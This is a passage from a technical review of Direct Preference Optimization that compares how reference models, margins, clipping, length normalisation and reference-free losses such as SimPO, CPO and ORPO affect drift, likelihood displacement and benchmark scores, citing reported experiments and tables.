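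It also includes the effect of the two additions. On the UltraFeedback pairs, clipping alone raised Llama 3's average of the length-controlled and raw scores from 23.1 to 28.7. On pairs Llama 3 wrote itself, the reported averages imply a rise from 41.1 to about 45. These gains are useful, but clipping also increases the total push on the policy, and the controlled comparison didn't test whether DPO would gain as much from a higher learning rate.

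Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can amplify label noise. A negative Δref means that the judge chose the response the model considers less likely. When the judge is wrong, DPO's fading weight limits the damage, whereas clipping keeps training the policy until it agrees with the judge. If the judge is a reward model, this could make overoptimisation worse.

### Measured reference margins

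If the reference only supplies targets, a constant might replace it. Çağatan and Akgün looked for evidence of this in a DPO run with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR. The average Δref in each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range, which they compare to SimPO's fixed margin. They suggest that in offline training the reference may mainly provide "a bounded margin signal rather than strong distributional control."

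The average of 64 independent pairs varies only an eighth as much as a single pair, so individual margins could vary widely even if the batch averages look almost constant. TL;DR summaries are also short, and margins between chat answers of several hundred tokens are likely to vary more.

Çağatan and Akgün explain the small margins by saying that both answers come from the reference. But they don't describe sampling the answers that way for this run, and the public TL;DR dataset contains summaries from other sources. The measurement is therefore probably weak evidence about self-generated pairs. Sampling from the reference also wouldn't explain why Δref is, in their words, "typically negative", because it is symmetric around zero until the judge chooses a winner. A negative Δref lowers the target for a pair, while SimPO's positive margin raises it.

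They conclude that the reference is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimisation in offline training. Many DPO runs got worse even with the reference in place, which fits the claim that it isn't sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, they trained the same Pythia model with SimPO, which has no reference. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every target margin they tried, and larger margins made this worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it did much better. In this setting, a lower learning rate can apparently replace the reference, but removing the reference without lowering the rate was harmful. SimPO also divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reference, and each setting had only one run.

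A more direct test would be to shuffle the Δref values among the pairs, or replace each with the average, then train with everything else unchanged. If a constant is good enough, the results should barely change.

### Other models as the reference

Liu and colleagues made a related change by taking the reference margins from a different model. They used the same UltraFeedback pairs, written by other models, as in their tests of β. The table gives the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score with each reference, with the best β in brackets:

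| Reference | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The starting model | 16.25 (0.01) | 10.46 (0.02) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 (1) | 7.85 (1) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 (0.01) | 11.17 (1) |

Mistral 7B gained four points from a stronger reference built on the same base model. Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, ended below its starting score with that reference. It also degenerated at β = 0.1, which had been safe when Tulu 2 was its own reference. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained.

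This supports part of the third view, because the best reference for Mistral 7B was not the model it started from. At β = 1, the reference also acts almost as a filter on the data. A pair starts with a weight of 0.993 if the reference's margin exceeds the policy's by 5, and 0.007 if it falls short by 5, so training concentrates on pairs where the reference gives the judge's preferred answer a larger margin than the policy does. The loss compares only whole answers, so it doesn't matter that Llama 3 and Tulu 2 divide text into different tokens.

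But the first view can also explain the Mistral result. The stronger reference itself scored 20.55, and the trained model ended just below that, which could have happened because the loss pulled it towards the reference. The Tulu results are evidence against treating the reference as a constant, since its margins would matter less if any similar number could replace them. Tulu's gain from the Llama reference was only 0.7 points, which could be noise.

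### A reference trained on the same pairs

Pan and colleagues choose the reference for the weights it gives the pairs. Their method, Pre-DPO, first trains the starting model on the pairs with DPO or SimPO. It then returns to the starting model and runs DPO on the same pairs, with the trained model as a "guiding" reference.

The guiding model has usually raised its margin on pairs that were easy to learn. Suppose it raised the margin by 20 on one pair and lowered it by 20 on another. At β = 0.05, the second run starts with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 on these pairs, whereas ordinary DPO would give both 0.5. The reference then pushes the policy in the direction the first run took.

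Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores rose in all eight comparisons:

| Model | Who wrote the pairs | DPO | DPO, guided by the DPO model | SimPO | DPO, guided by the SimPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT | Other models | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after SFT | Other models | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | The model itself | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
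| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | The model itself | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The gains on the single batch of self-generated pairs described earlier were modest, between 1.1 and 3.0 points, but longer training doesn't seem to explain them. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 35.2 after a second pass of ordinary DPO, which takes as much compute as Pre-DPO, and 39.3 after Pre-DPO.

Pan and colleagues also split UltraFeedback in half and trained a guiding model on each half. The guiding models did slightly better on the half they had trained on, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. This fits the idea that the useful information is about particular pairs, though differences this small could be due to chance.

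Pre-DPO and clipping weight pairs in nearly opposite ways. Pre-DPO lowers the weight of pairs that the guiding model failed to learn, on the assumption that they are too hard or conflict with other pairs. Clipping raises the weight of pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. Both beat DPO, so the success of either is weak evidence that it emphasizes the right pairs. Both methods also increase the weights overall. Pan and colleagues found that the mean and median weights at the end of training were higher with Pre-DPO than with DPO.

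### How a margin can limit drift

Even if the reference only sets a margin for each pair, that margin can affect how far the policy moves. When the reference is the starting model, the policy has to change the log-probability gap between the two responses by about the same amount on every pair before that pair's gradient weight becomes small. With other margins, it has to change the gap much more on some pairs.

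Suppose β is 0.1, one pair starts with a margin of −30 and another with +30, and training on a pair practically stops when its weight falls to 0.12. This happens 20 above the target:

| Target for the policy's margin | Movement of the pair at −30 | Movement of the pair at +30 | Mean squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δref | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Zero | 50 | 0 | 1,250 |
| max(0, Δref) | 50 | 20 | 1,450 |

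For randomly drawn self-generated pairs, KL(πθ‖πref) is roughly proportional to the mean squared movement while the policy is near its starting point. Using Δref should therefore cause the least drift of the three, and clipping the most. This is probably the best reply to the claim that a per-pair margin does nothing to restrain the policy.

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark results partly fit this prediction. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the two models trained on their own pairs lost 2.5 and 1.3 points with DPO, 3.5 and 4.5 with the clipped reference and its two additions, and 4.3 and 3.5 with SimPO. But across six benchmarks, the clipped version averaged 1.3 points more than DPO for Mistral and 0.5 less for Llama 3, so there was no general loss of ability.

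Wu, Wang and colleagues (*AlphaDPO*, 2024) use an implicit reference proportional to (πθ/πref)^α, which amounts to a margin that changes with how far the policy has moved on each pair. They prove that this implicitly controls the KL divergence between successive policies. This limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) keeps Δref and adds a second margin proportional to 1/πref(y⁺|x) + 1/πref(y⁻|x), so pairs that are unlikely under the reference get a higher target. For whole answers these inverses are enormous, above 10¹⁹ in the earlier 200-token example. The simplified version, which replaces the second margin with one tuned constant, looks much more practical.

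The effect of β on drift doesn't settle the disagreement. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that a larger β led to a smaller KL divergence, and Tang and colleagues note that DPO needs a larger β than IPO for the same regularisation. But a larger β makes each pair's weight fade after less movement whatever the target is, so the third view also predicts a smaller divergence.

Results from longer training are harder to reconcile with the idea that the reference keeps the policy close to it. When Song and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B for five passes over the fixed TL;DR pairs instead of one, the policy trained with DPO alone again drifted further from the reference than the policy trained with their added KL penalty.

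## Whether the reference stops preferred answers from losing probability

The preferred answer can lose probability during training even with a reference in the loss, because DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities and not on the preferred answer's probability alone. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

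### When a training step lowers the preferred answer

Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of log πθ(y⁺|x) and log πθ(y⁻|x), which are the directions in parameter space that raise each answer's log-probability fastest. A small step on the pair, with learning rate η, changes the preferred answer's log-probability by about

η · β · weight · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

The first term comes from raising the preferred answer's probability, and the second from lowering the rejected answer's, which also lowers the preferred answer's if the two depend on the parameters in similar ways. The preferred answer loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². For example, if g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, then g⁺·g⁻ is 1.2, which is larger than ‖g⁺‖² = 1, so the preferred answer loses probability.

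The reference affects only the weight, so it can change how much the preferred answer's probability falls on a single pair, but it can't make that probability rise instead.

Preferred answers are more likely to lose probability when the model writes its own pairs, because two samples y₁ and y₂ from one model often share an opening, a structure and many phrases, so their gradients g₁ and g₂ overlap. Similarity alone is not enough to cause the loss. If preferring y₁ to y₂ lowers the probability of y₁, then preferring y₂ to y₁ would raise the probability of y₂, because the two changes add up to a multiple of ‖g₁ − g₂‖². The preferred answer loses probability when the judge picks the answer with the smaller gradient, which is often the shorter one.

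### Drift alone lowers the model's own answers

For self-generated pairs, there is also an exact relation between displacement and drift. Averaged over answers sampled from the reference, log πθ(y|x) − log πref(y|x) equals −KL(πref‖πθ), which is never positive. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of the answers it used to write. If M is the average growth in the margin, then

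average change in log πθ(y⁺|x) = M/2 − KL(πref‖πθ)

Preferred answers lose probability, on average, once the KL divergence exceeds half of M, the growth in the margin. Early in training, M grows roughly in proportion to how far the parameters have moved, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. If M is 10 and the divergence is 2, preferred answers have gained 3 in log probability on average. When the parameters have moved three times as far, M is about 30 and the divergence is about 18, so preferred answers have lost about 3 relative to where they started.

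The relation holds for a large set of fresh pairs sampled at temperature 1, but only approximately for the training pairs, because the policy has been fitted to them. The relation suggests that a larger β, a lower learning rate or a shorter run can help indirectly by limiting how far the policy moves.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also appears outside the training pairs, with both preferred and rejected answers in a test set much less likely after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

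### Preferring No to Never

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest case, training on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether a model would make a given statement. The researchers chose the two answers themselves, so the pairs were not self-generated. After brief supervised training, they ran DPO on the prompt for 100 steps with β = 0.1. They repeated each test with ten different prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

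| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Largest gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" after a space |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" or "no" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" after a space |
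| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" |

Razin and colleagues trained OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability in each of the eight runs they kept. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to "no" after a space, which is a different token from "No".

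The table shows the largest fall between any two steps, which overstates the lasting damage. In four of the six tests, the preferred word had one of the three largest gains in probability by step 100. In the other two, the probability mostly ended up on other spellings of the same word. These tests show that displacement doesn't require long answers, many prompts or a small model. They are weaker evidence that a policy will settle on the opposite of what the judge preferred.

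Yes rises because of the direction in which training moves the model's hidden state. The hidden state is a vector h that summarises the prompt, and the model scores each token z by the dot product of h with that token's own vector, W_z. Training on this pair moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including much of their negative meaning.

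Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for No, (3, −1) for Never and (−2, 1) for Yes. Training then moves the hidden state in the direction (−1, 2). A small move of size s changes the score of Yes by +4s, No by 0 and Never by −5s. If Yes starts with a reasonable probability, it takes some from No. Training also adjusts the token vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state is frozen and answers are one token long, the preferred answer never loses probability.

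IPO's loss can pull the policy back towards the reference, but it did not reliably stop preferred answers from losing probability. OLMo's probability for "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and "Yes" and "Sure" were among the words that gained. The falls in the other models were smaller, but the learning rate was also ten times lower. Razin and colleagues also tried other values of IPO's coefficient. Lower values gave similar results, and higher values kept the log-probabilities from changing much. A strong enough pull towards the reference can therefore limit the loss of probability in IPO, but here it did so by limiting how much the model learned.

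### A model trained to refuse more and refusing less

The refusal experiment is the most relevant evidence for self-generated pairs. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, PairRM chose between them. The researchers then trained the model for one pass over this single batch of pairs, using standard DPO with the reference and β = 0.1.

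Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded a harmful answer over a refusal, and there was no competing goal of being helpful.

The pairs seem to be the cause. Both models already refused most prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal over another doesn't teach it to refuse more often, but lowering the rejected refusal's probability can make refusals less likely in general. Breaking ties at random led to similar results, so PairRM's preferences were probably not the cause. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also reduced refusals.

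On average, the preferred answers' log-probability fell by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Since the margin grew, KL(πref‖πθ) must have been at least as large as these drops if the relation between displacement and drift held for these pairs, which is a lot of drift for a run with the reference and a standard β.

But the training was unusually aggressive. About 370 training prompts in batches of 32 allow only about 12 updates, and Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that still lowered the loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was ten times the rate Sun and colleagues used for their self-generated pairs. Less aggressive training might have done less damage. The reference did not prevent the damage in this experiment, but it may have reduced it. We can't tell, because the experiment had no version without the reference and did not compare different β values.

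When Razin and colleagues repeated the training with human-labelled answers from a range of other models, the preferred answers gained probability and refusal rates did not drop. But every pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, and the learning rate was five times lower. The different result could be due to either of these changes as much as to who wrote the answers.

### Measuring similarity with CHES

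To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues define a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states as it reads the preferred answer, with one state before each token, and let H⁻ be the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The formula has the same form as the condition for a fall, with hidden states in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues derive it by treating every hidden state as a parameter that training can adjust freely and assuming very small training steps. They also replace a set of coefficients with 1. Only about 69% of these coefficients were positive, so the score is a rough approximation.

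The score still predicted well how much probability the preferred answers would lose. For each of three models, Razin and colleagues took five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group at a different level of the score, and ran DPO on each group separately. Other models had written the answers. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the low-scoring groups. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict the losses. The ranking by score also held for IPO on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human judgments.

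Neither β nor the reference's probabilities appear in CHES, because on a single pair they affect only the speed of displacement.

The score also depends heavily on length. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, a 200-token preferred answer and a 400-token rejected one would score 200 × 400 − 200² = 40,000. Swapping the labels would give −80,000. Many judges favour long answers, which should make displacement less common but may make the model's answers longer. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a version that divides by length, so that filtering wouldn't simply select long preferred answers. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to get the highest scores.

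### Filtering pairs or adding a likelihood term

Razin and colleagues then compared two remedies on the refusal task. One kept only the 5% of self-generated pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. The other kept all the pairs and added −λ · log πθ(y⁺|x) to the loss, which is the loss of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability:

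| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% of own pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |
| DPO, other models' pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

In the third row, filtering led to better refusal rates even though the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals, because most of the pairs left after filtering set a refusal against a non-refusal. A drop in the probability of preferred answers is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also check which answers gain probability.

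Filtering leaves few pairs to train on. Five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, and keeping more than about 15% made refusals fall again. A developer could get more usable pairs by sampling many answers per prompt until one refuses and another doesn't, but a model that nearly always refuses will rarely produce both.

The likelihood term adds λ‖g⁺‖² to the rate at which the preferred answer's log-probability changes. This amount is never negative and doesn't fade as the margin grows. The term needs no reference model, and reference-free losses such as CPO and ORPO include a similar term. On self-generated pairs, however, it trains the model to repeat particular texts it has already written, much like the Self-SFT runs that caused forgetting.

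Adding a likelihood term can also hurt general quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.37%, compared with 4.25% for DPO with a likelihood term and 4.56% for Cal-DPO, another method meant to limit displacement. The paper argues for training differently on difficult pairs rather than filtering them out. Its results are a good reason not to add a likelihood term by default, although the best choice may differ for a narrow task such as refusing.

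SimPO's division by length also affects whether the preferred answer loses probability. Razin and colleagues prove that giving the preferred answer a larger coefficient than the rejected one adds an upward push to the preferred answer's probability. SimPO does this only when the preferred answer is shorter, and it adds a downward push when the preferred answer is longer.

### Using the reference answer by answer

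A reference can guard against displacement more directly if the loss compares each answer with the reference separately. DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the preferred answer's probability falls below its starting value. While active, the penalty multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by a constant above 1, so the rejected answer's gradient has to overlap with it more before the preferred answer's probability falls. The theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* covers this kind of loss, but the paper's experiments did not include DPOP.

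*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) gives a more basic reason why ordinary DPO needs such a change. The KL penalty in RLHF sums πref(y|x) · ρ log ρ over all possible answers, where ρ is πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x). Pipano, Sabach and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which penalty applies.

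Under the restricted penalty, lowering an answer's probability can reduce the penalty. If ρ is the answer's probability divided by its reference probability, ρ log ρ is negative for ρ below 1 and smallest at ρ = 1/e, or about 0.37. The full penalty also counts the answers that gain the lost probability, which cancels this benefit, but the restricted penalty leaves them out. If some answer outside the pairs has at least as high a reward, the best policy cuts every answer in the pairs to 0.37 of its reference probability or less. If the outside answer's reward is 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the factor is e⁻³, or about 0.05. This result describes ideal solutions and doesn't prove that gradient descent will reach them.

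Their method, SquaredPO, replaces ρ log ρ with ½(log ρ)², which is smallest at ρ = 1. The resulting loss divides each answer's log-ratio by ρ, so if a preferred answer falls to a tenth of its starting probability, its log-ratio is multiplied by ten compared with DPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that placing the function's minimum at ρ = 1 or above is necessary to avoid displacement in the ideal solution, but not that it is sufficient.

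They tested SquaredPO by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on fixed TL;DR pairs, which the model had not written, with β = 0.01. Preferred answers still lost probability, but less than with DPO. Of those that fell during the first pass under DPO, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's summaries beat those of the untrained model:

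| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO mostly prevented damage from training too long. After one pass, no method was clearly best, and none improved much on the untrained model. The results also give some independent support to χPO, which also applies the reference model to each answer separately and degraded much less than DPO. A test on self-generated pairs would be even more useful, because the problem is worst for refusals and other near-identical answers.

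### How much the preferred answer matters

Displacement seems more worrying if DPO learns mainly from the preferred answers, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that their quality matters more than that of the rejected answers. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and UltraFeedback prompts, with answers that came mostly from other models and were scored by a reward model. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the preferred answer from low quality to the best available raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred answer was always the best one, changing the quality of the rejected answer moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5.

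The first comparison also widens the gap between the two answers, so the study varied quality and gap separately. With nearly equal gaps, training on better preferred answers gave a score of 33.0, compared with 24.3 for worse ones. With the same preferred answers, cutting the average gap from 3.54 to 1.92 reward points lowered the score by only 1.4 points. This is consistent with the refusal experiment, because two answers can be close in quality and still differ greatly in wording and hidden states.

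The study also derives what DPO would learn with unlimited data. If preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions πw and πl, the best policy is proportional to

πref(y|x) · (πw(y|x)/πl(y|x))^(1/β)

An answer gains from this only if it is more common among winners than losers. When paired refusals get random verdicts, each refusal is equally common among winners and losers, so the ideal policy would be the reference itself. The ideal solution therefore doesn't predict the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues saw, which was a failure of real training on limited data. Another theorem in the study is that a training step doesn't change the probability of an answer absent from the data, but the rise of Yes shows that this doesn't hold for real networks.

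Sampling rejected answers from the current policy might remove much of the downward pressure. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* considers pairing these with fixed, high-quality preferred answers. The average gradient of log πθ over the policy's own samples is zero, so at small β the rejected answers' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel, leaving something close to supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty. In the paper's UltraFeedback experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers. The cancellation doesn't hold when the model writes both answers, because the judge's choice makes the rejected answers a biased sample.

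### When displacement is harmless

Many prompts have a huge number of good answers, so a policy can become less likely to write a particular one while getting better at the task. For example, a policy that moves from "Yes" to "yes" has lost nothing of value. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there.

Displacement, the loss of probability from preferred answers, is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, probability that leaves a correct solution will usually go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason displacement can be harmful there, and cites several earlier reports that DPO reduces performance on mathematics and reasoning. Refusals are also risky, even though there are many ways to refuse, because when the model has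 learned to avoid one of them, the most likely alternative may be to comply.

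## What changes when the reference is dropped or lengths are normalised

Deleting Δref from the DPO loss removes a target for each pair and a correction for length. Most reference-free losses replace Δref with something else.

### What each loss puts in the reference's place

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each answer's log-probability by its length and set the same target margin, γ, for every pair. If |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and s(y) = log πθ(y|x)/|y| is its average log-probability per token, the SimPO loss is

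L = −log σ( β · [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)] − γ )

Length-normalised DPO makes the same division but keeps the reference. With sref(y) for the reference's average, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)] − β · [sref(y⁺) − sref(y⁻)] )

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that the reference's margin per token replaces SimPO's γ. They expect this to make training less sensitive to wrong labels than it is with SimPO, because it puts more weight on pairs that the reference already separates in the judge's favour.

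CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) doesn't divide by length. It drops the reference and adds the same kind of likelihood term that Razin and colleagues tried:

L = −log σ(βΔθ) − λ · log πθ(y⁺|x)

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) has a likelihood term too, but it compares odds. If p(y) = e^s(y) is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, the loss is

L = −log p(y⁺) − λ · log σ( log[p(y⁺)/(1 − p(y⁺))] − log[p(y⁻)/(1 − p(y⁻))] )

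*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the chosen and rejected responses have similar average log-probabilities per token, ORPO's comparison of them is nearly a reference-free DPO loss with length normalisation and β = 1/(1 − p(y⁻)). ORPO therefore normalised by length before SimPO did.

The earlier pair of 300-token answers, with log-probabilities of −210 and −240, shows how differently these losses begin. The averages are −0.70 and −0.80 per token. The table gives the starting weight on the comparison between the two answers, with β = 0.1 for CPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO:

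| Loss | Uses the reference | Divides by length | Likelier answer preferred | Less likely answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length-normalised DPO | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SimPO | No | Yes | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| ORPO | No | Yes | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| CPO | No | No | 0.047 | 0.953 |

CPO has the same lopsided weights as DPO with Δref deleted. Dividing by length nearly removes the imbalance, and it also helps when the answers differ in length. In the earlier example with answers of 200 and 400 tokens, where every token has a probability of 0.8, both average log-probabilities are −0.22, so SimPO starts with a weight of 0.73 whichever answer the judge prefers.

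SimPO with γ = 0 is the same as length-normalised DPO with a reference that gives every token equal probability, because such a reference gives every answer the same average log-probability and so cancels. Zhao and colleagues interpret a positive γ as a different imaginary reference, one whose average log-probability is higher for the preferred answer by the same amount in every pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that amount is 0.5 per token, or 150 over a 300-token answer. No real model would match the judge's preferences so strongly and uniformly, and this imaginary reference has no connection with the starting model. On this reading, γ sets a target margin but does nothing to keep the policy near the starting model.

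### How hard SimPO keeps pushing

SimPO's β is numerically much larger than DPO's, but it multiplies the average log-probability per token rather than the sum. On 300-token answers, β = 2 in SimPO puts the same coefficient on the total log-probability as β = 0.0067 in DPO. SimPO is therefore loosely constrained by DPO's standards, and γ loosens it further.

For the weight in the example to fall to 0.12, the preferred answer's average log-probability has to exceed the rejected one's by 1.5. That requires the total margin to rise by 420 or 480, depending on which answer the judge preferred, whereas a rise of 20 is enough in DPO with β = 0.1. An average log-probability can't exceed zero, so SimPO can reach this point only if the rejected answer's log-probability falls by at least 0.7 per token, or 210 in total. Training will usually end long before that, so the learning rate and the number of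 steps limit how far the policy moves.

Meng and colleagues give much the same explanation for why SimPO works without a KL penalty. They credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the ability of language models to learn new things without forgetting what they already know. They acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate, but they saw no such collapse in well-tuned runs.

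They also found that raising γ made the policy rank more held-out pairs correctly but reduced the average log-probability of the preferred answers. As γ increased, chat scores rose and then fell.

### SimPO's results on both kinds of pairs

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO in 2024 on models that are now old, but their experiments are still useful because they included self-generated pairs. For two instruction-tuned models, they sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the starting model at a temperature of 0.8. PairRM scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. They did this once, before training. Two other models, fresh from supervised fine-tuning, trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

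| Model | Who wrote the pairs | Before | CPO | ORPO | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | Other models | 8.4 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | Other models | 6.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | The model itself | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | The model itself | 26.0 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |

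SimPO's lead over DPO is about the same whether the model or others wrote the pairs. The lead should have been larger on self-generated pairs if the reference was redundant there but protected the model when others wrote the pairs. However, the starting models and the judges also changed with the source of the pairs, and SimPO differs from DPO in more than the missing reference.

SimPO's lead over DPO varies more when other runs are included, among them the comparisons by Yuan and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues reported earlier. It ranges from 2.6 to 9.9 points on other models' pairs and from −2.5 to 5.5 on self-generated pairs. The −2.5 comes from Pan and colleagues, and the 5.5 from a later run by Meng and colleagues, in which a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, labelled Llama 3's own answers. In that run, DPO scored 48.2 and SimPO 53.7 after length correction, but their raw win rates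 were both 47.5. SimPO gained more from the correction because its answers were 11% shorter.

Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the larger leads. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral 7B with SimPO from three more random seeds and got an average of 31.4, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

Unequal tuning is a more serious concern. Meng and colleagues tried three values of β for DPO, the smallest being 0.01, and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. They tried four learning rates for each method. Later comparisons show that the best β for DPO on similar data can be well below 0.01.

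### Which change matters

Meng and colleagues also took SimPO apart and added its components to DPO, using both Mistral models. These are the length-controlled scores:

| Loss | Other models' pairs | The model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin γ | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
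| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Dropping the reference without dividing by length works badly. On the model's own pairs, DPO gained 9.7 points over the starting model, while SimPO without length normalisation gained only 2.0. Liu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in an unnormalised reference-free loss on other models' pairs. Using self-generated pairs therefore doesn't make it safe to simply delete Δref. The size of the gap is less certain, because removing the division makes log-probabilities hundreds of times larger, so the result depends on choosing a suitable new β.

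The constant γ seems to matter less when the model writes its own pairs. Setting it to zero lowered SimPO's score by 4.7 points with other models' pairs and by 1.2 with self-generated ones. Adding γ to DPO didn't help with either kind of pair. Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO's performance fell steadily as they increased γ, so they concluded that γ acts as a substitute for a reference.

Comparing length-normalised DPO with SimPO at γ = 0 should isolate the effect of the reference, since both losses divide by length and neither has a constant target. The reference raises the score by 4.2 points when the model trains on other models' pairs and lowers it by 9.2 points when it trains on its own. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that a model trained on its own pairs does better without a reference.

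The figure of 21.7 for length-normalised DPO looks unreliable, however. If both answers in a pair have L tokens, length-normalised DPO with coefficient β is identical to ordinary DPO with coefficient β/L. Meng and colleagues say that preferred and rejected answers in Mistral's own pairs had comparable lengths, so normalisation should have changed little except the effective β and the relative weight of pairs with long and short answers. The 5.1-point drop from ordinary DPO could easily come from a poor choice of β. SimPO with γ = 0 scores 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO, which is a more plausible estimate of what Mistral gained from the change of loss.

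This experiment varies both the loss and the source of the pairs, but it also varies the starting model. Sun and colleagues trained the same models on both kinds of pairs, but only with DPO. Combining the two designs would show whether self-generated data change how useful the reference is.

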